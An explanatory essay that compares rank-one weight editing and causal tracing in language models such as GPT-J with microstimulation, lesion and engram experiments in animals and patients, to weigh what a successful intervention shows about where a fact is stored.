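# What brain stimulation and lesion studies imply about locating facts by editing a language model's weights

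## What a weight edit is and what is inferred from it

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A weight edit is a deliberate change to some of these numbers, meant to alter one behaviour or fact and nothing else. Engineers want such edits because they could correct an error without retraining the model. Researchers also want them as evidence, because if changing one small part of a model changes one fact, the fact may be stored there. Neuroscientists have reasoned similarly about the brain since the nineteenth century, by stimulating or damaging one region and observing the effect on behaviour, and have often found that this reasoning can be wrong.

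In the best-known edit, described in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed one matrix in one layer of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The change carried over to sentences they had not used to make the edit. Given the opening words "You can get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower by", the edited model described a train journey to Rome. Given a sentence about what stands across from the tower, it produced the Vatican. They claimed an accurate understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*", based on edits like this one and measurements of which internal states carry a fact through the network.

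The inference is that the layer held the fact because changing the layer changed the fact. This is now the usual interpretation of the method, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The same group's page for its follow-up work, *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, describes ROME as having found memorised facts at a specific location in the network. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes it as first identifying the parameters responsible for retrieving a fact. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, describes it similarly, although its own experiments skip the search for the right layer and use a software package's default. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) disagrees, arguing that these methods act more on "brittle patterns of token expression" than on factual knowledge.

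### Where a fact could sit in a transformer

GPT-J is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. In each layer two components compute something and add it to each token's vector:

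h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a(i, l) is the output of the attention component, and m(i, l) is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP works on each token separately. Each layer adds its outputs to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next word. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", attention therefore has to move anything the model has computed at "Tower" to "of" before it can affect the answer.

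Most of the argument about storage concerns the MLP. It multiplies its input vector by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function, which gives a much longer vector k. It then multiplies k by a second matrix W to get its output, Wk. Meng and colleagues, building on a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues, treat this as a memory lookup. In their account, k is the key, a pattern that identifies the Eiffel Tower, and Wk is the value, which carries properties of the tower.

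One matrix can hold many such pairs. If the keys k₁, k₂, … each have length one and are at right angles to one another, then the matrix W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … returns v₁ when it multiplies k₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ equals 1 and the products with all the other keys equal 0. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.) Real keys overlap, so each lookup also returns a little of the other values, and changing one pair can change the results for other keys.

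The facts in these experiments are triples of a subject s, a relation r and an object o, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). To test whether a model has a fact, the experimenter writes s and r as the start of a sentence and checks whether the model continues with o. Each triple states a fact in one direction only. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits.

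### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. This involves running the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the experimenter saves every vector h(i, l) and notes the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise hides which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
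3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but overwrites the vector at one token and one layer with the vector saved from the clean run. The remaining layers compute as usual, and the experimenter reads off the probability of "Seattle" again.

The effect of a state is the probability that restoring it brings back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

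effect(i, l) = p(o | noisy s, r, clean h(i, l)) − p(o | noisy s, r)

Dividing the effect by the whole loss, p(o | s, r) − p(o | noisy s, r), usually gives a fraction between 0 (no recovery) and 1 (full recovery). In a trace that Hase and colleagues show for the Space Needle, noise cuts the answer's probability from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.462, its effect would be 0.461, or half the loss. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the answer can be recovered.

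Meng and colleagues drew such maps for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% after the noise. Two places stood out on the maps. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, as expected, since the answer has to appear there. The other was the last token of the subject's name, in much earlier layers. Restoring a single vector at that token, around layer 15, raised the average to 15.0%, recovering a little over a third of the loss.

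Meng and colleagues then asked which component was responsible, but their method could locate it only coarsely. Restoring the output of a single MLP did almost nothing. They got a comparable recovery, again to 15.0%, only when they restored ten consecutive MLP outputs at once, centred on layer 17. They also froze the MLPs at the subject's last token in their noisy state. Restored vectors in the low layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept it. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it. In an early version of this hypothesis, they added that any one of the middle layers could equally well store any given fact, so they were proposing a band of layers from the start.

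The averages also hide exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and the last token, "Electric", hardly mattered.

Causal tracing changes activations, the temporary values that a model computes for one prompt, and leaves the weights untouched. It is a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another run. A large effect shows that a state carries enough information about Seattle to restore the answer. It does not show whether the nearby weights store the fact, and Meng and colleagues offered the weight edit as the test of that.

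### How ROME writes a new fact

ROME treats the matrix W of one middle-layer MLP as a memory and writes one new key-value pair into it. For example, the new pair can encode the triple (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Rome).

1. Choose a layer. For GPT-2 XL Meng and colleagues used layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effects in their traces.
2. Find the key k. Run the model on text that ends in "Eiffel Tower" and read off the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. This vector depends somewhat on the words that come before, so ROME averages it over a small sample of randomly generated openings (twenty, in the paper's detailed settings).
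3. Find the value v. Search by gradient descent for a vector that makes "Rome" probable when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search minimises −log p(Rome) + λD. The term D is a measure of how far the replacement shifts the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a", and λ, set to 100, says how much that shift counts. The penalty is there to keep the tower a tower. The search runs for at most 20 steps and changes no weights.
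4. Write the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the old matrix and W′ the new one. Before the edit, the layer returns Wk for the tower, so v − Wk is the correction it needs. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that the layer ordinarily receives. C measures how strongly the entries of those keys vary together, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text. The denominator (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which always gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

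The formula is the solution to a least-squares problem: keep the old keys as close as possible to their old values, on condition that the new key returns exactly the new value. Multiplying both sides by k confirms that the condition holds, since the fraction cancels and leaves W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. For the key q of some other subject, say the Louvre, the result is

W′q = Wq + c(v − Wk), where c = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

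The number c measures the overlap between the two keys after C discounts the directions that many keys share. It is 1 for the tower. If it is close to 0 for the Louvre, the edited model still places the Louvre in Paris.

The edit makes W′k = v true whatever W contained beforehand, even if W held nothing about the tower. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) stresses that ROME starts from the fact that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory, and applies the same update inside Mamba, a language-model design that is not a transformer. The value v is whatever vector the search found to produce "Rome". So when the edited model completes the original prompt with "Rome", that is weak evidence about how it used to produce "Paris". Better evidence would come from testing whether the change extends to rewordings, whether it spares neighbouring facts, and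 whether the same edit fails at other layers, though Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeds at nearly every layer they tried in GPT-J.

The new fact is in the edited weights by construction, since subtracting the added matrix makes the model answer "Paris" again. The dispute is over whether W held the association with Paris before the edit.

### Stimulating, damaging and silencing the brain

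Microstimulation drives nerve cells with small current pulses through a fine electrode. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates* (2023), Yun, Mishler and colleagues applied single pulses of 5 to 50 microamperes (µA, millionths of an ampere) to the motor cortex of awake macaques. The pulses evoked spikes, the electrical discharges by which nerve cells signal, and a period of inhibition lasting up to 150 milliseconds typically followed.

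To produce a movement, experimenters usually deliver a train of pulses and raise the current until something moves. *Radial nerve injury causes long-lasting forelimb sensory impairment and motor dysfunction*, a study of rats, used 10 pulses in 40 milliseconds at currents from 20 to 250 µA. *Characterizing Evoked Movement Patterns and Connectivity in Sensorimotor Cortex After Sensory Loss*, a study of squirrel monkeys, used 150 pulses over half a second at 60 to 150 µA. Both studies recorded a site as "no response" if it yielded no movement at the highest current. ROME's search for v similarly adjusts the intervention until the desired output appears.

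Electrically stimulating a point in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, makes a monkey's eyes jump to the part of the visual field that the stimulated cells represent. Wurtz (2015) describes this classic result in *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* and adds that the current probably activates cells that rarely fire together in normal life.

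A lesion is permanent damage to a brain region. Surgeons can remove tissue by suction, destroy it with electric current, or inject a chemical that kills the nerve cells but leaves the surrounding structure recognisable under a microscope. After experimenters removed part of a monkey's primary visual cortex, the monkey at first could not detect brief flashes in the matching part of its visual field.

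Reversible inactivation temporarily silences a brain region. Experimenters can inject muscimol, a drug that acts on the receptors for one of the brain's inhibitory transmitters, cool the tissue, or shine light on cells that carry a light-sensitive protein. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, cooling and drugs act for minutes to hours, while light allows control to the millisecond. Muscimol in the superior colliculus delays a monkey's eye movements and distorts their size and direction. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* notes that muscimol has the advantage of silencing cells at the injection site without blocking nerve fibres that pass through it.

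Ablation is the language-model counterpart of a lesion. It removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero. A weight edit has no exact counterpart in lesion or stimulation experiments. It resembles microstimulation because it forces an output that would not otherwise occur, but it changes the connections themselves, whereas a brief current mainly adds activity to existing connections.

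### Four claims about a site

When a researcher intervenes on a layer or a patch of cortex and sees an effect, they may make any of four claims about that site.

- The site *can drive* the effect: intervening there can produce it. Someone can move a car by pushing on its rear bumper, though the bumper does nothing to move the car on an ordinary drive.
- The site *is used* for the effect: it contributes in ordinary, undisturbed operation. An office worker who takes the lift to the sixth floor every morning uses the lift, even though the stairs would also get her there.
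- The site *is needed* for the effect: the effect fails when the site is removed. If someone pulls the fuse out of a radio the music stops, and yet there is no music in the fuse.
- The site *stores* what the effect depends on: the learned information resides in the site's own connections. An address book stores a telephone number in the ink on its page. The lamp that someone reads it by does not.

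The Eiffel Tower edit shows that the edited layer can make the model answer "Rome", just as stimulating the superior colliculus shows that it can cause an eye movement. Nobody seriously disputes this. Researchers in both fields disagree about which other claims an intervention supports, and under what further conditions. Meng and colleagues drew a conclusion about where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues object that a successful edit alone does not show that changing that component was necessary, or that editing another part of the network could not have produced the same change in behaviour.

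## The case that a successful intervention shows where something is stored

Few researchers who use interventions to find where something is stored would infer its location from success alone, the inference Hase and colleagues object to. These researchers choose the site beforehand using a separate measurement, from which they also predict what the intervention should do there. The induced memory or judgement appears where a real one would and not elsewhere, and the same intervention has less effect at other sites. If all this holds, they argue, the simplest explanation is that the site does the job they ascribe to it. Neuroscientists developed this argument over several decades, starting from cases that lacked most of this evidence.

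### Penfield's patients

Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated on people with epilepsy while they were awake, which was possible under local anaesthetic because brain tissue does not feel pain. Before removing anything, he stimulated the cortex with a weak electric current to find where the seizures began and to avoid damaging speech. In most places the current produced something simple, such as a twitch, a tingling or a flash of light. When he stimulated the temporal lobe, at the side of the head, some patients reported whole experiences. One woman heard an orchestra playing a tune, and heard it again each time Penfield returned to the same spot. She hummed along and thought someone was switching on a gramophone in the operating theatre. A young man from South Africa found himself laughing with his cousins on a farm at home, while knowing that he was in Montreal.

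Penfield and Phanor Perot gathered these cases in *The Brain's Record of Auditory and Visual Experience* (1963). Penfield had stimulated the cortex of 1,132 patients, including the temporal lobe in 520. Forty patients reported experiences of this kind, which is 7.7% of the 520 and 3.5% of the whole group. Stimulation of the other lobes produced no such experiences.

He concluded that the brain keeps a lasting record of whatever a person has attended to, and he compared it to a tape recording. He had better reasons than one would guess from the percentages. The experiences ran forward at the pace of ordinary life and stopped when he lifted the electrode. Stimulating the same spot could bring back the same scene several times. His strongest reason was that an electrode delivering identical pulses to everyone cannot supply a particular tune, so the tune must already have been somewhere in the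 patient's brain.

That last point is hard to dispute, but it establishes only that the record is somewhere in the brain. Penfield at first placed it in the temporal cortex, close to the electrode. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) he called this a mistake and held that the current had activated a record stored farther away. Critics have since doubted that the experiences were memories at all. Penfield could not have settled either question during surgery, because he had no independent way of knowing what a site contained before he stimulated it.

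### Predicting the effect from recordings

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, describe an experiment on the middle temporal area (MT) in monkeys. In this region of visual cortex, more than 90% of the cells each fire most strongly for a particular direction of motion. Neighbouring cells respond most to the same direction, so a weak current can stimulate a group of cells that share a preferred direction.

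The monkeys watched a patch of dots in which some moved together in one direction while the rest moved at random. Each monkey judged which of two opposite directions the dots were moving in and answered by looking at one of two lights. Lowering the percentage of dots that moved together made the task harder. The experimenters followed the same procedure at each site.

1. They lowered an electrode into MT and recorded which direction the nearby cells preferred, accepting the site only if the preference stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres.
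2. They placed the dots in the part of the visual field to which those cells responded, and set them to move either in the preferred direction or in the opposite one.
3. On a random half of the trials they passed pulses of 10 µA through the same electrode for as long as the dots were visible.
4. They compared the monkey's choices with and without the current.

They did this at 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of them, and at 29 of those 30 it moved the monkey's judgements towards the direction that the stimulated cells preferred. The effect could be large, equivalent in one experiment to making an extra 7.7% of the dots move together and in another to 20.1%.

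The match between the effects and the recordings matters more than the size of the effects, because an effect alone would not rule out distraction, disturbed tissue or a push on the eyes. Distraction or disturbed tissue might well have changed the monkey's choices, but there would be no reason for the choices to shift in the direction the recording had identified. If each effective site had been equally likely to push either way, the chance of 29 or more of the 30 agreeing with the recordings would have been about three in a hundred million. On one pass of the electrode, the experimenters found cells with opposite preferences only 250 micrometres apart, and stimulating the two places biased the monkey in opposite directions. The positions of the two lights also varied from site to site, so a simple push on the eyes is an unlikely explanation.

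Newsome and colleagues had two further kinds of evidence. They recorded from 60 single cells during the task and measured how well an ideal observer could judge the direction from one cell's firing, compared with its firing for the opposite direction. For 76% of the cells, that observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's own, so these cells carried information the monkey could have used. They also injected a toxin that killed cells in a small part of MT. The next day the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction in the matching part of its visual field. Its performance on the other side was unchanged, as was its ability to judge the orientation of stationary stripes. The monkey recovered within a week. A lesion of all of MT on one side left a permanent but milder impairment, and they attributed part of the recovery to other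 pathways. They therefore concluded only that judgements in this task depend "in part" on MT. In the terms set out earlier, they had good evidence that MT can drive these judgements and is used for them, and some evidence that the best performance depends on it.

Later work on MT strengthened the match. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer when ready and found that stimulation sped up decisions for the preferred direction and slowed those for the opposite one. A review, *Playing the electric light orchestra*, gives a reason for pairing the current with a visible stimulus, which Penfield's patients did not have: the artificial signal should combine with the natural one, and the result may be closer to normal cortical activity.

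The match is informative because it does not always occur. Baba, Nishio and Komatsu (2021), in *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons in the Macaque Inferior Temporal*, looked for it in a region further forward on the temporal lobe, where some cells respond more to shiny objects than to dull ones. Monkeys judged whether an object was glossier than a reference sphere. Stimulation shifted their judgements significantly in 11 of 53 sessions, towards "glossier" in eight and towards "less glossy" in three. But the effective sites tended to lie slightly in front of the places where gloss-selective cells were found, and at one site the cells preferred glossy objects while the current made the monkey judge them duller. Silencing the tissue with muscimol significantly reduced the monkeys' sensitivity in only one of 11 injections. Baba and colleagues suggest that the current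 may have excited passing nerve fibres more than the cells beside the electrode. They conclude that the region belongs to a network for judging gloss, which is a weaker claim than the one Newsome and colleagues could make for MT.

In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the size of the shift at each site as well as its direction. They trained artificial neural networks whose units lie on a sheet, with similar units close together, as in cortex. They showed 4,000 images to two macaques with electrode grids in the same general region that Baba and colleagues studied, and placed a simulated grid on the network's sheet where its responses best matched those from the real grid. They then simulated a current at each site and tested the animals on the combinations of site and images for which the network predicted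 the largest change in choices.

Predicted and observed shifts correlated at r = 0.53 across the two monkeys, so the predictions accounted for roughly 28% of the variation. Correlation is a stricter test than agreement in direction, but the evidence for it is weaker. In that experiment, the monkeys' choices did not shift significantly from baseline overall. In a second experiment, on one monkey, they did (p = 0.043), but the correlation fell to 0.09. Mehrer and colleagues attribute the drop to the declining signal from the implants, and they have not yet compared their chosen sites with randomly selected ones.

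### Making a memory artificially

In all of these tasks the monkey judges something in front of it. MT works out the direction of motion from the dots on the screen, and we don't need to suppose that it stores anything. A claim about storage needs a different test. Martin, Grimwood and Morris (2000) proposed one in *Synaptic Plasticity and Memory*, which assesses the hypothesis that the brain stores memories as changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. One of their criteria for accepting the hypothesis was mimicry. If the hypothesis is true, artificially producing the pattern of synaptic changes that stores a memory should make an animal behave as if it remembered an event that never happened.

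Meeting the criterion requires more than Penfield did, because the experimenter must write the memory as well as evoke it. No experiment had met it when it was proposed. Researchers soon came closer by putting light-sensitive proteins into chosen cells, which let them activate only those cells.

Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, used mice with a genetic switch controlled by an antibiotic in their food. Without the antibiotic, any cell that became strongly active in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, began to make a light-sensitive protein. The experimenters removed the antibiotic, gave the mice electric shocks in one box, and restored the antibiotic, so the light-sensitive cells were those that had been active while the mice learned to fear that box. They then moved the mice to a different box, where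 the mice had never been shocked, and shone light into the dentate gyrus. The mice froze, a sign of fear, much more when the light was on than when it was off.

The controls are important to the argument because they show that the effect depended on which cells the light reached and on what had happened to the animal while those cells were active. Light did not cause freezing in mice that had similar numbers of light-sensitive cells but had never received a shock, or in shocked mice whose active cells made only a fluorescent marker. It also did not frighten mice that had learned to fear one box when their light-sensitive cells were those that had been active in a different, harmless box.

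Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, let mice explore a harmless box while the active cells in one part of the hippocampus became light-sensitive. The next day they put the mice in a second box and shocked them there while light activated the cells labelled in the first. Back in the first box, the mice froze, although they had never been shocked there. They did not show this extra fear in a third, unfamiliar box. The same procedure with cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, produced no false memory.

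In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) made certain nerve fibres in rats sensitive to light. These fibres carry sound signals to the amygdala, which fear learning depends on. The researchers then paired pulses of light on the fibres, instead of a tone, with shocks. Afterwards the light alone frightened the rats, which pressed a lever for a reward less often while it was on. Light delivered in a slow pattern that produces long-term depression (LTD), a lasting weakening of synapses, removed this fear. A rapid pattern that produces long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of synapses, restored it.

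These are the best cases from brain research for inferring where something is stored from a successful intervention, though none quite meets the criterion. Liu and colleagues reactivated cells that an ordinary shock had already recruited, and did not artificially alter any connections. Ramirez and colleagues created a memory of something that never happened, but the animal stored it through its own learning, with a real shock. Nabavi and colleagues changed the connections and so came closest in that respect, but the rats had already learned the association from real shocks, and strengthening the connections restored what weakening them had suppressed.

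A weight edit comes nearer to mimicry in some ways. An editor changes a trained network's connections directly, without further training, and the model then answers as if it had learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. But mimicry requires the same change that learning would have made. An editing formula produces whatever change satisfies its equations, and the method doesn't require checking whether training would have produced a similar one.

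### Tracing and editing together

The argument for locating facts in a language model combines the two patterns. Causal tracing takes the place of the recordings in MT, and the edit takes the place of the stimulation. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the published version of the paper that introduced ROME, Meng, Bau and colleagues report a stronger peak in the traces than in the early version. Restoring the best single state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost to the noise. At that token, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at 1.6, which supported their hypothesis that the middle-layer MLPs recall facts.

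If, as hypothesized, a middle MLP looks up facts about a subject, then writing one new pair into it should change the fact however someone phrases the question, and should leave other subjects alone. To test this, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduces CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that the model initially rates as unlikely. Each comes with rewordings of the same claim and with neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other sights in Paris for the Eiffel Tower. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and it spares a neighbour if the old answer stays more probable there.

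The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training on the new statement, limited to one layer. The constrained version adds a penalty on the size of the change. MEND trains a second network to predict how the weights should change. Knowledge Neurons (Dai et al., 2022) edits individual units that it has linked to a fact.

| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred in rewordings | Neighbours spared |
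|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

Almost every method could force the new answer, but only ROME also produced it for rewordings while keeping answers about neighbours about as accurate as in the unedited model. In GPT-J it scored 99.1% on rewordings and 78.9% on neighbours, against 83.0% for neighbours with no edit. After a ROME edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed the same. Meng and colleagues use this combination to distinguish a changed fact from a memorised sentence. Similarly, the freezing of Liu and colleagues'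 mice could be distinguished from general alarm because it depended on the right cells.

They then applied ROME at every layer and at several token positions, and got the best results at the subject's last token. Both generalisation and specificity peaked there in the middle layers, with generalisation highest at layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, altered other facts too much, or both. Their claim to know where and how facts are stored rests on this agreement between the edits and the traces.

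Causal tracing and editing do agree, but more loosely than recording and stimulation do in MT. Newsome and colleagues could predict from their recordings what stimulating a site would do. A causal trace predicts only where an edit should work well, and the editor supplies the content of the edit by searching for v. Penfield could at least argue that his electrode contained no tune, but an editor who has just written the answer into the weight matrix cannot make that argument. The comparison with fine-tuning is also less clear-cut than it looks, because both methods change a single layer, and ROME's advantage may come as much from how it writes as from where.

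### The same argument for single neurons

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, accept the reasoning but think ROME locates facts too coarsely. They point out that it often damages other facts about the edited subject, which CounterFact does not test because its neighbourhood prompts are about different subjects. For example, after ROME changed the American actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic.

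Their method, FiNE, starts from the hypothesis that specific neurons store each fact. A neuron here is one entry of the long vector k inside an MLP, together with the column of W that the entry multiplies. For each word t of the answer, they score neuron i by how far it pushes the model towards that word:

c(i, t) = kᵢ × (UW)ₜᵢ

Here kᵢ is the neuron's activity at the end of the prompt, and U is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every word. FiNE picks the highest-scoring neurons, about 20 for each fact, and alters only their columns. For the fact that Pooja Hegde is a citizen of India, the top neuron in GPT-J was in layer 17, and the words it favoured most included "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai". This evidence is closer to the recordings in MT than a causal trace is, because it shows which words the neuron favours, and those words fit the fact.

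In LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion weights, FiNE's edits succeeded 99.9% of the time and ROME's 98.7%. FiNE did much less damage to other facts about the same subject, which survived 92.6% of the time, compared with 49.1% after ROME. It also carried the new fact over to other names for the subject more often, in 89.8% of cases against 72.2%, and changed about 97,000 weights where ROME changed 45 million. The more narrowly targeted method was more precise, as one would expect if it had found something closer to the fact's real location.

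Pan and colleagues then ran a control that few others have, replacing the chosen neurons with random ones and keeping everything else the same. The edits still succeeded in 85.6% of cases in GPT-J, 98.9% in LLaMA-2 and 100.0% in LLaMA-3. Transfer to other names for the subject fell from 90.6% to 60.8% in GPT-J and from 89.6% to 79.0% in LLaMA-3. Choosing the right neurons improved the quality of the edits, but in the newer models it hardly affected whether they succeeded. The neurons that FiNE selects also lie mostly in higher layers than the ones ROME edits. Both methods are presented as finding where a fact is stored, and both change it successfully, but they locate it in different places.

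### What the argument assumes

A successful intervention is evidence that something is stored at a site only if success would have been less likely had it been stored somewhere else. As a ratio:

support = p(success | stored here) ÷ p(success | stored elsewhere)

When the ratio is 1, success is no evidence of location. Pan and colleagues' control gives a rough estimate of the ratio, if we assume that their chosen neurons hold the fact and random ones do not. In LLaMA-3, the ratio for the edit taking hold is 100.0 to 100.0, or 1. For transfer to other names, it is 89.6 to 79.0, or about 1.13. In GPT-J, the ratio for transfer is about 1.5, which is some evidence of location, but much weaker than the MT experiment produced.

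The case therefore assumes that intervening elsewhere would not produce the same effect, and its proponents have tested this to different degrees. Penfield had stimulated the other lobes. Newsome and colleagues showed that stimulating a part of MT that represents a different part of the visual field did little or nothing, but they left open whether other areas along the motion pathway would give the same result. Ramirez and colleagues tried CA1 and did not get the effect there. Meng and colleagues tried every layer, a more complete search than any neuroscientist could do, but they reported averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues later checked fact by fact whether causal tracing picks out the best layer to edit.

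Meng and colleagues also weakened the assumption that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored, since their published paper keeps the conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. Their results may favour the middle layers as a group over the early and late ones. But if the conjecture is right, an edit at layer 18 would work just as well for a fact that training had put in layer 15, so its success would not show which of the two layers held the fact.

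## The case that stimulation shows only what a site can be made to do

Critics of stimulation experiments usually accept that the effects are real. They object that current forced into tissue can change behaviour for reasons that have little to do with what the tissue ordinarily does, and that repeating the experiment will not reveal this. In terms of the support ratio, they think stimulation is fairly likely to succeed even when the function lies elsewhere. They cite cases in which a stimulated site seemed to have an obvious function until experimenters changed the animal's surroundings, the length of the stimulation, the pathways downstream or the animal's training.

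### The hunger centre

Physiologists of the 1950s and 1960s found that electric current in the lateral hypothalamus, a region near the base of the brain, could make a well-fed rat eat. Current through other electrodes made rats drink or gnaw. Many concluded that the hypothalamus contains separate centres for hunger and thirst, and that any electrode that made a rat eat must be in the hunger centre.

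Elliot Valenstein, Verne Cox and Jan Kakolewski tested that conclusion in *Modification of Motivated Behavior Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of the Hypothalamus* (1968). They gave each rat food, water and a block of wood, stimulated it, and noted what it did. If it ate, they took the food away and kept stimulating through the same electrode at the same settings. After a while the rat began to drink or gnaw instead, about as dependably as it had eaten. When they put the food back, the stimulation produced both the old behaviour and the new one.

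A hungry rat that finds no food keeps looking for food instead of chewing wood, so the current cannot simply have been making the rats hungry. Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1970), in *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation*, described significant differences between natural hunger or thirst and the states in which current makes a rat eat or drink, and argued that the hypothalamus has much less anatomical specificity than researchers commonly assumed. On this kind of view, the current excites the rat in a fairly general way, and what the rat then does depends on what is within reach and on that rat's own dispositions.

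Devor, Wise and colleagues thought this went too far. Their paper, *Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*, studied 17 rats that both ate and drank when stimulated. Food intake reduced the evoked eating but not the evoked drinking, and water did the reverse. Depriving the rats of food or water had the opposite effects. General excitement would not explain this pattern, so the current probably does act through the ordinary controls of hunger and thirst. But this does not show that the site is a hunger centre, since stimulation also made the same rats drink. Fibres from the two systems may run through the same spot, with an electrode too coarse to separate them. Either way, an experimenter who had tested the rats only with food would have wrongly called the site a hunger centre.

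### What the current made patients remember

In *On the Permanence of Stored Information in the Human Brain* (1980), the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Geoffrey Loftus re-examined Penfield's published reports of what patients experienced during stimulation, which many psychologists took as proof that the brain keeps everything. They found that few patients had reported any experience, and that most of those had only heard voices or music, or seen a person. Only a handful described something like reliving an event, and Loftus and Loftus thought even those accounts looked more like reconstruction than playback.

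A scene can feel like a memory without being one, as in a dream, and Penfield could seldom check which it was. The patient's report is good evidence of what the current made her experience, but much weaker evidence that the experience was already stored, which Penfield needed to infer.

In *Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation* (2017), Jonathan Curot and colleagues reviewed eight decades of such reports and added cases of their own. They found memories of many kinds, but most had little detail and only a few concerned a particular event in the patient's life. They concluded that the reports do not support the idea that the brain keeps a highly stable and detailed record of the past. Still, 94.1% of the stimulations that produced a memory were in the temporal lobe, even though surgeons had also stimulated the frontal and parietal lobes. Memories of specific events came only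 from stimulating the hippocampus, while stimulating the neighboring rhinal cortex mostly produced personal facts. So the critics have a strong case against Penfield's claim about what the brain stores, but a weaker one against the claim that temporal-lobe sites have something particular to do with memory.

Some of the variety in these reports may come from the stimulation settings. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug) compares studies of the human visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex (V1). In earlier studies, which generally used 50 pulses a second, some patients reported faces or scenes from memory. In more recent ones, which used 200 pulses a second, patients saw only spots of light or colour. Results also differ for the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. In one study, stimulation at two-thirds of the face-selective sites in this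 part of the brain either produced face-related hallucinations or briefly stopped patients naming familiar faces. In another, stimulating the fusiform face area produced nothing or a plain spot of light. Results from V1 are much more consistent. People see a small light, usually where V1's map of the visual field predicts it.

### The motor cortex dispute

Experimenters traditionally map the motor cortex with pulse trains shorter than about 50 milliseconds, which produce only a twitch. Michael Graziano, Charlotte Taylor and Tirin Moore thought these too brief to reveal much, because a monkey's natural reach lasts about half a second. In *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex* (2002), they stimulated awake monkeys for 500 milliseconds at a time.

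The monkeys then made movements that looked purposeful. Stimulating one site made the hand close into a grip and move to the mouth, and the mouth opened. The hand went to the same final position wherever it started. Neighbouring sites tended to bring the hand to neighbouring positions, so together the sites formed a rough map of the space around the body. Graziano and his colleagues proposed that the motor cortex is organised partly around useful postures rather than separate muscles.

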